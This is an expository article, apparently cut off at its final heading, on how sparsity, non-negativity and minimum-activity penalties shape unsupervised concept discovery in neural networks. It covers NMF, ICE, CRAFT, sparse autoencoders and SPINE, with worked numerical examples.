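# Sparsity, positivity and minimum-activity penalties in unsupervised concept discovery

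## What a concept basis is, and how a sparse one can still be useless

Unsupervised concept discovery methods aim to identify what a trained neural network represents without using labelled examples of each concept. They look for directions in the network's internal space that match things people recognise, such as wheels, brick or the colour red. Most require explanations to be sparse, meaning that only a few concepts apply to any one input. This is sensible because a photograph contains only a few of the objects it could contain, and people can read a short list. But uninformative concepts can easily be sparse too. Researchers have therefore also required non-negative coefficients and a minimum share of inputs on which each concept must appear, and have penalised concepts that resemble one another.

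### Patches, directions and thresholds

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a chosen layer is the network's internal representation of the input. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, write it as z = Φ(x), where x is the image and Φ is, for example, the first ten layers of a classifier. They note that a single coordinate of z typically mixes several human concepts, so reading the coordinates one at a time seldom shows clearly which concepts are present.

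Convolutional networks are the classic kind of image classifier. A convolutional layer with D filters turns an image into a grid of vectors, each containing D numbers that describe the patch of the image around its position in the grid. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a small standard classifier, D is 512. Concept discovery treats each of these vectors as an image patch.

A concept detector consists of a direction w and a threshold b. It fires on a patch x when w·x − b > 0, where w·x is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w and x. Suppose, in two dimensions, that w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 1. The detector fires on the patch (1, 1), where w·x = 1.4, but not on (2, −0.5), where w·x = 0.8, even though the second patch's first coordinate is twice as large. The boundary between firing and not firing is flat and perpendicular to w, and b sets how far the boundary lies from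 the origin.

A concept basis is a set of such directions. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, though some researchers keep them so, as Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) do in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. The comparison basis they trained from labels had 660 directions in a 512-dimensional space, too many for all of them to be perpendicular. On ResNet18, the average angle between two directions was still about 86 degrees, though the closest pair was only 45.5 degrees apart.

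The choice of directions matters a lot for interpretability. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the space of a 256-unit layer from AlexNet, an early image classifier. A rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it. Yet the number of distinct human concepts that lined up with a single axis fell by 80%. Interpretable directions are therefore unusual and have to be searched for.

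### Why look without labels

The older way to find a concept's direction starts from examples. A researcher gathers images that show the concept and images that do not, feeds both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting vectors. The concept's direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews this approach and a 50-person experiment that supports it. Participants had to judge whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. With heatmaps of important pixels, 52% judged correctly, about the same as guessing. With scores for named concepts, they were almost always right.

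Labelling takes a lot of work, though, especially when somebody has to mark every pixel, and labelled street scenes do not help with X-rays. A second objection would apply even if labels were easy to get. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) ask in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* how anyone could know beforehand which concepts a given network encodes. A classifier trained on examples of "wheel" tests only whether the network's vectors separate wheels from other things, so this approach misses any distinction that nobody thought to test. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, likewise distinguish supervised probes, which test for a property named in advance, from methods that learn directions from unlabelled data.

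Such unnamed distinctions may be the valuable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or Go can settle on solutions its developers did not anticipate. Recovering those solutions would let us learn from the network as well as audit it. Without labels, however, the search needs some other standard for a good direction.

### Concept discovery as dictionary learning

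Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several apparently different methods share one standard: the concepts should rebuild the network's activations. Collect n activation vectors of p numbers each and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. Then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

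A ≈ U Cᵀ

The k columns of C are the concept directions, called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Row i of U lists how much of each atom goes into the activation vector for input i, which is approximately u_i1·c_1 + u_i2·c_2 + … + u_ik·c_k. The methods minimize the sum of squared errors, ‖A − UCᵀ‖², under different constraints on U and C.

| Method | Constraint on U | Constraint on C | How it describes one input |
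|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | None | One concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | CᵀC = I: unit directions at right angles | Nearly all concepts, with plus and minus signs |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | U ≥ 0 | C ≥ 0 | A sum of some concepts, with nothing subtracted |
| Sparse autoencoder | U = ψ(A) for a neural network ψ, with few non-zero entries | None | A few concepts from a large stock |

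Tighter constraints on U make the reconstruction less accurate. Fel and colleagues compared PCA, non-negative factorisation and k-means on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16,000 images per class. On the classifier ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative error (0.54) and no coefficients at zero. Non-negative factorisation had an error of 0.57 with 44% of coefficients at zero, and k-means had an error of 0.66 with 95% at zero. But PCA's concepts were the least stable, changing much more than those of the other two methods when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the data. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of concepts is useful.

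The sparse autoencoder needs a fuller definition, because it has become the standard tool for language models. It is a small network with two halves. In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly adapted, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

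z = σ(W_enc(x − m) + e)

x̂ = W_decᵀ z + m

Here m is a learned offset, e holds one adjustable constant per unit, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. The atoms are the directions that W_dec assigns to the units, and z corresponds to a row of U. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping few entries of z non-zero, either by penalizing their total size (L1) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK).

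The pressures toward accurate reconstruction and sparsity limit each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the reconstruction term, an encoder could produce sparse labels that preserve nothing of the original activation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that ReLU, the usual choice for σ, is not enough on its own to produce sparsity, because it replaces negative numbers with zero but leaves every small positive value in place.

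A ReLU unit in the encoder is a concept detector in the sense above. Unit i is active when w_i·(x − m) + e_i > 0, which is a direction with a threshold. Unlike a plain detector, it also outputs an amount, and it has a decoder direction that need not be the same as w_i.

Sparse autoencoders usually have many more units than the activation has dimensions. The reason is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. With so many directions available, the data do not determine which ones to use. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can learn very different concepts.

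### Few active per input, and how often each one fires

"Sparse" can mean that few features are active on each input or that each feature is active on few inputs. In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues distinguish the two using a table with a row for each feature and a column for each example. A column with few active features has per-input sparsity, which they call population sparsity, a term from neuroscience. The number of inputs on which a feature is active, counted along its row, gives its firing rate. They note earlier work in which the two kinds of sparsity did not necessarily go together.

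The invented example below has four detectors and ten image patches. Patches 2, 5, 7 and 9 show wheels, and a 1 means the detector fires.

| Detector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
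| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Active on this patch | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |

No patch activates more than two of the four detectors, and the average is 1.4. This result is respectable by the per-input standard but nearly useless, because together the four detectors indicate only whether a patch shows a wheel.

Q is a dead detector. A sparsity penalty does not discourage it, because a row of zeros has the lowest possible penalty. Doumanoglou and colleagues encountered this problem when they designed a search with a sparsity measure but no reconstruction term. Their measure, an entropy, compares the detectors' outputs on a patch only with one another, so a patch can count as sparsely described even when no detector fires on it.

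P fires on every input, so it cannot help tell them apart. The same paper also describes how this can happen. All patches may go to one detector, and the detectors left empty make the sparsity target easier to reach. Requiring good reconstruction does not rule this out, because a direction that is always active can lower the error by supplying what all the activations have in common. Ngiam and colleagues mention that the leading components of PCA are active almost all the time.

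Large sparse autoencoders can show both faults at once. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with the same architecture and dictionary size on networks for language, images, proteins and genomes, and the share of dead units ranged from under 5% to over 95%. They also worked out that in the extreme case, where the average activation vector is very large compared with the variation around it, the same k units can be selected for every input at the start of training. With 8,192 units and k = 64, exactly 64 units are then active on each input, which satisfies the sparsity constraint, but the other 99.2% are dead.

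R and S are near-duplicates. Both detect wheels, but each fires on different ones. Per-input sparsity discourages two copies from firing together, but it does not discourage them from existing, because one detector for all four wheels would add just as many 1s to the table. The firing rates do not reveal the duplication either, since 20% looks healthy for each detector. Finding it requires comparing the detectors' directions or what they respond to.

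Older work on feature learning addressed the first two faults by making all features equally active. Ngiam and colleagues rescale every feature to the same average squared activity, and they report that this prevents the same features from always being active. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (Romero, Radeva and Gatta, 2014) goes further. Its training target allows one active output per input and requires every output to fire on the same number of inputs, so the target cannot contain dead outputs. On STL-10, a small image classification test, features learned this way gave 56.6% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for Ngiam and colleagues' method.

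That kind of accuracy is little evidence of whether a person could recognise the features, and it is odd to require human concepts to fire equally often. In Bau and colleagues' labelled image collection, the average colour label applies to 59,250 images and the average scene label to 38. A search that forced "black" and "greenhouse" to fire equally often would have to split "black" into several features or make the "greenhouse" feature fire on other images too. A minimum firing rate, with or without a maximum, is a weaker constraint.

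Researchers use "positivity" both for such floors, which require each detector to fire on some share of inputs, and for restrictions on sign. In non-negative matrix factorisation, the concept coefficients (the entries of U) cannot be negative, so a description can contain some amount of wheel but not a negative amount. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar restriction on the weights that express a class in terms of concepts, on the grounds that negative weights are harder to interpret. Neither requirement implies the other. Detector Q's coefficients are all zero, so it meets the sign restriction but never fires. A PCA component can be positive on half the inputs and negative on the rest, which would satisfy a firing floor but violate the sign restriction.

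### Names and scores from labelled images

A direction found without labels has no name. The usual way to name it is Network Dissection, a procedure from Bau and colleagues that uses labels only after the search is over. Their image collection, Broden, merges several existing datasets and covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. It has 1,197 classes, according to the longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). Most images are labelled pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

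The procedure tests how well each unit outlines a concept. It runs all of Broden through the network and sets the unit's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its values, over all images and positions, lie above it. It enlarges the unit's grid of values to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. For every concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the marked region shares with the concept's label divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over all of Broden. The unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues rate a layer by counting the different names its units receive. The same steps work for any direction in the space. Doumanoglou and colleagues use them with thresholds that their method learns instead of the top 0.5%, and they choose names on one part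 of Broden and score them on another.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked area and the labelled area are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. For common concepts, however, the 0.5% rule makes the cut-off harder to reach. If sky fills a fifth of the area that counts towards the score, a unit whose marks all fall on sky has an IoU of at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 and fails. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters how many units pass but not how networks rank, which supports using the score to compare networks but does not show that a unit that passes 0.04 is a good detector.

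They also tested the names with human raters, who saw 15 images with a unit's strongest regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The procedure named one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered", a texture, where people saw windows.

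Shared names are harder to interpret. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports a search for 512 directions in ResNet18, of which 407 passed the 0.04 mark but had only 269 different names. Some directions that share a name may be near-duplicates, like R and S. Others may detect different things for which the vocabulary has only one name, such as the front and the side of a car. Doumanoglou and colleagues also found repeated names and see them as a possible strength, because a method that allows one direction per concept would miss a concept that the network spreads over several directions. They concede that a basis of fixed size then describes fewer different concepts.

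A more serious limit is that the vocabulary leaves some concepts out. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will not score well, however clear the concept is to a person. Its score then looks the same as that of a unit that detects nothing in particular. This matters most for the distinctions a network draws that nobody had thought to name, which were the reason for searching without labels. For a direction without a usable label, Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest looking at the patches with the largest projections onto it, which brings back the human inspection that Zhou and colleagues had set aside as too slow for large networks.

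## Non-negative matrix factorisation: concepts that only add

Researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) long before anyone applied it to deep networks. Paatero and Tapper published a version in 1994, and Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that it could split photographs of faces into noses, mouths and eyes. In the notation of the previous section, it looks for the matrices that solve

minimise ‖A − UCᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0

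The constraint on U rules out negative entries but sets no minimum level of activity. The constraint on C rules out negative entries in the atoms too, so no atom can cancel what another has added.

### Why forbidding subtraction tends to give parts

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and we record its activations on three patches. One patch shows a wheel, one a window, and one both. The table describes the patches with two NMF atoms and with two PCA directions (not scaled to unit length, to keep the numbers simple).

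| Patch | Activations | NMF: amounts of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | PCA: amounts of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Window | (0, 1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

PCA and NMF both describe the patches exactly. PCA's first direction captures what the patches have in common and its second captures the contrast between wheel and window, so a window is the common part minus the contrast. NMF cannot subtract, so it cannot use a contrast in this way. An atom that mixed wheel and window would add some window to the wheel patch, and no other atom could remove it. Minimising the reconstruction error therefore pushes each atom towards something that can appear without the others.

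Finding U and C together is not a convex problem, so a solver can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one. With either matrix fixed, though, finding the other is convex. Lee and Seung's algorithm alternates between two updates, where ⊗ and ⊘ multiply and divide matrices entry by entry:

U ← U ⊗ (AC) ⊘ (UCᵀC)

C ← C ⊗ (AᵀU) ⊘ (CUᵀU)

Suppose a new patch has activations (4, 3, 2) and the two NMF atoms stay fixed. An initial guess of one unit of each atom reconstructs (2, 2, 2), with a squared error of 5. The patch's entries are 11 and 7 in AC, and 6 and 6 in UCᵀC, so the update multiplies the two amounts by 11/6 and 7/6. The new amounts, 1.83 and 1.17, reduce the error to 0.22. A second update gives 1.95 and 1.07, and further updates approach the exact amounts, 2 and 1. Because every factor is non-negative, no amount can fall below zero. But an amount that is exactly zero stays zero,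 so these updates cannot revive a dead concept.

### When the factorisation is not unique

NMF tends to learn parts, but it isn't guaranteed to. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), Hoyer reran NMF on two collections of face photographs. The atoms were again local features on the collection Lee and Seung had used, but on the other, whose images were less carefully aligned, each atom was a ghostly image of a whole face.

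A low error also does not show which atoms are right. Suppose the three patches above are missing and we have only (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4), both of which mix wheel and window. The original atoms still reproduce them exactly, in amounts of 2 and 1 for the first patch and 1 and 2 for the second. But so does a factorisation whose atoms are the two patches themselves. Its "concepts" are mostly-wheel and mostly-window, and a person would draw different conclusions about the network from them. Replacing an atom with two copies, each used in half the amount, also leaves the error unchanged.

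Donoho and Stodden studied separability, a condition that picks out one answer. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) states it for text, where the atoms are topics and the coordinates are words: every topic must have an anchor word, with non-zero weight in that topic only. In our example, the first neuron is an anchor for the wheel atom and the third for the window atom. The first neuron's activations on the two patches are 4 and 2, exactly twice the amounts of wheel. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) uses this property to read one factor off the data and then recover the other, and proves that "almost anchor" words still give good estimates when the data are noisy. Requiring anchors rules out the blended atoms, because they have none, whereas minimising the error alone does not.

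This condition is implausible for neural networks. An anchor neuron responds to only one of the concepts, so if every concept had one, there would be little need to search for directions. If we swap the roles of the two matrices, the condition instead requires each concept to appear alone in some patch. This is more plausible for small image patches, though it fails for concepts that always occur together, such as a wheel and its tyre. The three-patch example satisfies both versions of the condition, and its factorisation is unique apart from the order and scale of the atoms.

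### Hoyer's sparseness constraint

Hoyer observed that the sparseness of NMF is a side effect that the user cannot control, and proposed setting it directly. For a vector x with n entries, his measure is

sparseness(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the vector's length. The score is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. The wheel atom (2, 1, 0) scores 0.53 and the blended atom (4, 3, 2) scores 0.08, so a demand for sparse atoms would settle the ambiguity above in favour of the original pair.

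The user chooses a sparseness for the atoms, for the coefficients, or for both. After each step that reduces the error, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the nearest non-negative one that has the required sum and length. On the badly aligned faces, raising the sparseness of the atoms from 0.5 to 0.75 changed them from whole faces to parts of faces. On patches of natural scenes, plain NMF had found round blobs, but a coefficient sparseness of 0.85 produced edge and line detectors.

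Hoyer's constraint on the coefficients applies to each concept across all inputs, so it is closer to a rule about firing rates than to per-input sparsity. A concept with equal coefficients on every input has a sparsity of 0, so any target above 0 excludes it. The algorithm also fixes the Euclidean norm of each concept's coefficients at 1, so they cannot all be zero. However, a concept's atom can still shrink until the concept contributes nothing, and concepts can still duplicate each other.

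More sparseness does not always make concepts more part-like. When Hoyer required sparse coefficients instead of sparse atoms on the well-aligned faces, the atoms became whole faces, because each one had to account for more of an image. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer's sparseness measure because rescaling a vector leaves its score unchanged, but acknowledges that it arguably measures skewness. The vector (10, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.72 despite having no zeros, which is higher than the 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0).

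### ICE: can people recognise the concepts?

Olah and colleagues used NMF in 2018 to group a network's activations for display. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) built a full explanation method on it, called ICE. ICE takes images from one class, records the last convolutional layer, and treats every position in every image as a row of A. ReLU has already removed the negative values. The method is "invertible" because UCᵀ can replace the real activations in the network, which shows how often the predictions change. In the networks studied, only averaging and a linear step follow this layer, so each concept has the same weight in the class score for every image.

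By this test, PCA was the most faithful to the network, NMF was close behind and k-means was worst. Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class, and the gap between NMF and PCA widened as the number grew. With 30 or more concepts, classifying with either method's reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

They then tested 157 people in nine groups, one for each combination of three factorisation methods and three classifiers. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five options in the same class, each illustrated by five example images. After five practice images, they answered 15 questions, where guessing would have given 20% accuracy on average.

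| Classifier and images | NMF | k-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three cases (p < 0.001), but it beat k-means significantly in only one. The groups averaged about 17 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Zhang and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20%, which may have raised the averages. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the first classifier, the PCA group was 78.3% confident and the NMF group 77.7%, although the PCA group was right about half as often.

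### CRAFT: do the concepts help people predict the network?

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to understanding a classifier than to recognising a concept. Its method collects images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and cuts random crops from them. It averages each crop's activations over all positions and factorises the result into 25 concepts. To explain a new image, it keeps C fixed and solves for non-negative amounts, as in the worked example.

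CRAFT adds three things to the factorisation. If a concept looks muddled, it takes the 10% of crops that activate the concept most and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. It estimates a concept's importance by randomly scaling the concepts' coefficients and measuring how much of the variation in the output involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. It also traces each concept back to pixels to produce one heatmap per concept.

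Over three sessions, participants in the main study learned to predict a classifier's answers. In each session, they saw five images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Between 22 and 32 people saw CRAFT's explanations in each task. ACE is an older method that clusters image segments.

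| Task | CRAFT | Best ordinary heatmap | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Leaves, hard for non-experts | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Red fox or kit fox, with many errors | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

On the husky task, participants given CRAFT explanations reached 95.5% accuracy by the last session, compared with 62.9% for those given no explanations. On the leaf task, CRAFT's advantage over heatmaps was tiny, and on the fox task, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. The comparison with ACE does not isolate the effect of non-negativity, because the two methods also cut up images and rank concepts differently.

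A separate study asked 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept. The experts succeeded 70.2% of the time and the others 61.1%, well above the 20% expected from guessing. With sub-concepts, the experts reached 74.8% and the others 67.0%, but only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. These results suggest that crops sharing a concept do belong together, but neither study compared NMF with another way of factorising the same activations. Among the human experiments described here, only ICE's made that comparison.

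Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their solver may yield non-unique solutions, but they find the low variance between runs reassuring. They measured variance in how the class score changes as concepts are added or removed, so a low value does not show that each run finds the same concepts.

*A Holistic Approach*, a later paper by Fel and colleagues, tests this more directly by comparing the directions found on different subsets of the images. On ResNet50, the score was 0.14 for NMF, 0.38 for PCA and 0.08 for k-means, where lower is more stable. NMF came second on stability, reconstruction error and sparsity for all three networks they tried. They favour NMF because they consider it a good compromise and because PCA can reconstruct negative activations, which a layer with ReLU never produces. Their framework includes sparse autoencoders, which also appear in an illustration of concepts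 for "rabbit", but they did not score them, so the study does not show whether NMF is better than an autoencoder.

### Fixing the coefficients with language

ICE, CRAFT and NMF itself are now common baselines for newer methods. The Concept Basis Extraction study, discussed later, compares against NMF on five image networks. FACE, a 2025 successor, adds a term that keeps the classifier's predictions on the reconstructed activations close to its predictions on the original ones.

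*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition, which fixes U in advance and learns only C. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat, and a filter removes near-duplicates. The method then draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the image, and uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well each marked image fits each phrase. These scores become U. With U fixed, the problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a new image, the method fixes C and solves for the amounts.

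The evaluation covered 500 ImageNet classes on ResNet34. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and the deletion score measures how far it degrades as they are removed. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
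| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Plain NMF on the same activations | 0.942 | 0.507 |

Letting the method learn U as well, which turns it back into plain NMF, cut the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507 and left accuracy unchanged. So two factorisations can preserve the classifier's predictions equally well and still differ greatly in how much those predictions depend on their top concepts. FACE has the highest deletion score without using language, so language is not the only remedy.

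The concept names are less reliable than the scores. On photographs of skin lesions, the deletion score fell to 0.418, and the concepts mostly traced the lesion's border instead of the interior that dermatologists examine. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the concept "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. Akash and colleagues report both as failures. Their method also cannot discover a distinction that the language model does not propose, because that distinction has no column in U. This defeats part of the purpose of unsupervised discovery.

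### What the method cannot handle

NMF needs non-negative activations. ReLU produces them, but SiLU, which many newer networks use, turns an input of −1 into about −0.27, and no sum of non-negative atoms can reproduce a negative number. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) switched to Semi-NMF for this reason. Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the atoms have either sign. Atoms can then cancel one another, which weakens the argument that they represent parts. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, drop the sign restriction altogether for CLIP's representations and use an L1 penalty to keep the coefficients sparse.

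Non-negativity also does not guarantee a short explanation. Schrodi and colleagues used NMF to find 3,000 concepts for ImageNet and described each image by its similarity to all of them. On average, 2,999.5 concepts contributed to the classification of an image. These similarities are not the coefficients in U, but they are rarely zero because two non-negative vectors have zero similarity only if they share no active neuron. To shorten the explanations, the researchers had to add a learned threshold for each concept and a sparsity penalty, which reduced the number of concepts to 21 and accuracy from 79.6% to 79.0%.

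Someone also has to choose the number of concepts, and the usual scores favour a large one. In Akash and colleagues' tests, going from 10 to 100 concepts per class raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956, but a list of 100 concepts is hard to read. They chose 25 to match the other methods.

If there are as many concepts as neurons, the factorisation can be trivial. U = A and C = I satisfy every constraint with zero error, and each "concept" is one of the original neurons. Hoyer's sparsity constraint on the atoms rules this out for any target below 1, because an atom with a single non-zero entry has a sparsity of exactly 1. A target very close to 1 still pushes the atoms towards single neurons.

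## Target firing rates for text: SPINE and ClassifSAE

Non-negative factorisation does not specify how often a concept should be active. Other methods set a target activity level for each unit of an autoencoder and add a penalty when the unit misses it. Researchers first used such penalties on images and later on text.

### The Kullback-Leibler penalty

Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes, describes an autoencoder whose hidden units have outputs between 0 and 1. The average activity of unit j over m training inputs is

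ρ̂_j = (1/m) Σ_i a_j(x_i)

where a_j(x_i) is the unit's output on input i. The user picks a target ρ, typically a small number such as 0.05. Training then minimises the reconstruction error plus a constant β times

Σ_j [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂_j) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂_j))]

Each term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the distributions are two coin flips, with probabilities ρ and ρ̂_j of heads. The divergence is zero when ρ̂_j equals ρ and grows without limit as ρ̂_j approaches 0 or 1.

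With ρ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, the penalty for a nearly silent unit with an average of 0.001 is 0.05·ln(50) + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.999), or about 0.15. For an overactive unit with an average of 0.2, it is about 0.09. So the penalty discourages both dead units and units that are active all the time.

A larger penalty doesn't always mean a stronger correction, though. Training adjusts a unit in proportion to the slope of the penalty multiplied by the slope of the unit's output function. Ng's units use the sigmoid, which is almost flat where its output is near 0. For a unit with the same output on every input, the product is exactly ρ̂ − ρ, which is −0.049 for the silent unit and 0.15 for the overactive one. The silent unit has the larger penalty but gets a correction only a third as strong. A ReLU unit that is off on every input would get no correction, because its slope is zero when it is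 off.

The penalty also measures a unit's average activity rather than how often it fires. A unit that outputs 0.05 on every input meets a target of 0.05 exactly, and so does one that outputs 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, but only the second would be useful as a concept detector.

Makhzani and Frey (2014) further objected in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* that the penalty works only for certain targets, that a good β is often very hard to find, and that the formula breaks down for ReLU units, whose average activation can exceed 1. Their alternative enforces the rate directly by keeping each unit's largest k% of activations in a batch of training inputs and setting the others to zero. Every unit then gets some training from every batch, which prevents dead units.

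Makhzani and Frey found that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a high k gave small local features that were too primitive for classification. A lower k gave longer pen strokes and better classification. When they lowered k too far, the features became too global to split a digit into parts.

### SPINE: a ceiling on average activity

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) adapted these ideas to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. It started from two popular sets, GloVe and word2vec, both with 300 dimensions. The individual dimensions are hard to interpret. For example, one of the strongest GloVe dimensions for "mathematics" has "kashmir", "algorithms" and "heat" among its top words.

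SPINE trains an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 15,000 common words, and the hidden activations become the new word vectors. A capped ReLU keeps each activation between 0 and 1, so the vectors are non-negative. The loss has three parts:

L = RL + λ₁·ASL + λ₂·PSL

The reconstruction loss (RL) is the average squared distance between a word's original vector and its reconstruction. SPINE adds random noise to the inputs during training, which makes the vectors 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction loss.

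ASL, the average-sparsity loss, replaces the Kullback-Leibler penalty:

ASL = Σ_h (max(0, ρ_h − ρ*))²

where ρ_h is the average activation of unit h over all words and ρ* is the target, which they set to 0.15. Because of the maximum, only activity above the target costs anything. Subramanian and colleagues point out that they chose this deliberately. The table shows the difference between the two penalties when both have a target of 0.05.

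| Average activity | Kullback-Leibler | SPINE's average-sparsity loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.2025 |

SPINE therefore penalizes units whose average activity is above the target but not those below it, so a dead unit adds nothing to this penalty. The penalty can still indirectly spread activity over more units. Subramanian and colleagues compare two cases, each with two units and outputs of 0 or 1. In the first case, one unit is off for every word and the other is always on. In the second, each unit is on for half the words. An L1 penalty is the same in both cases, but with ρ* = 0.15, the average-sparsity loss is 0.72 in the first and 0.245 in the second. The loss is higher in the first case only because one unit is overactive. If the other units can reconstruct the input without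 exceeding the target, no term in the loss pushes a dead unit to become active again.

PSL, the partial-sparsity loss, deals with units that are slightly active all the time:

PSL = (1/|D|) Σ_X Σ_h Z_h(X)·(1 − Z_h(X))

Here Z_h(X) is the activation of unit h on word X, and |D| is the number of words. The product is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so the loss pushes small values down and large values up. A unit with activation 0.15 on every word has an average-sparsity loss of zero but adds 0.1275 to the partial-sparsity loss. A unit with activation 1 on 15% of words and 0 on the rest adds nothing to either loss.

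Adding this term made the vectors 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, at comparable reconstruction loss. The researchers also tried replacing both terms with an L1 penalty. At a given reconstruction loss, the L1 version scored lower on an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together. Neither comparison involved human judges.

### The word-intrusion test

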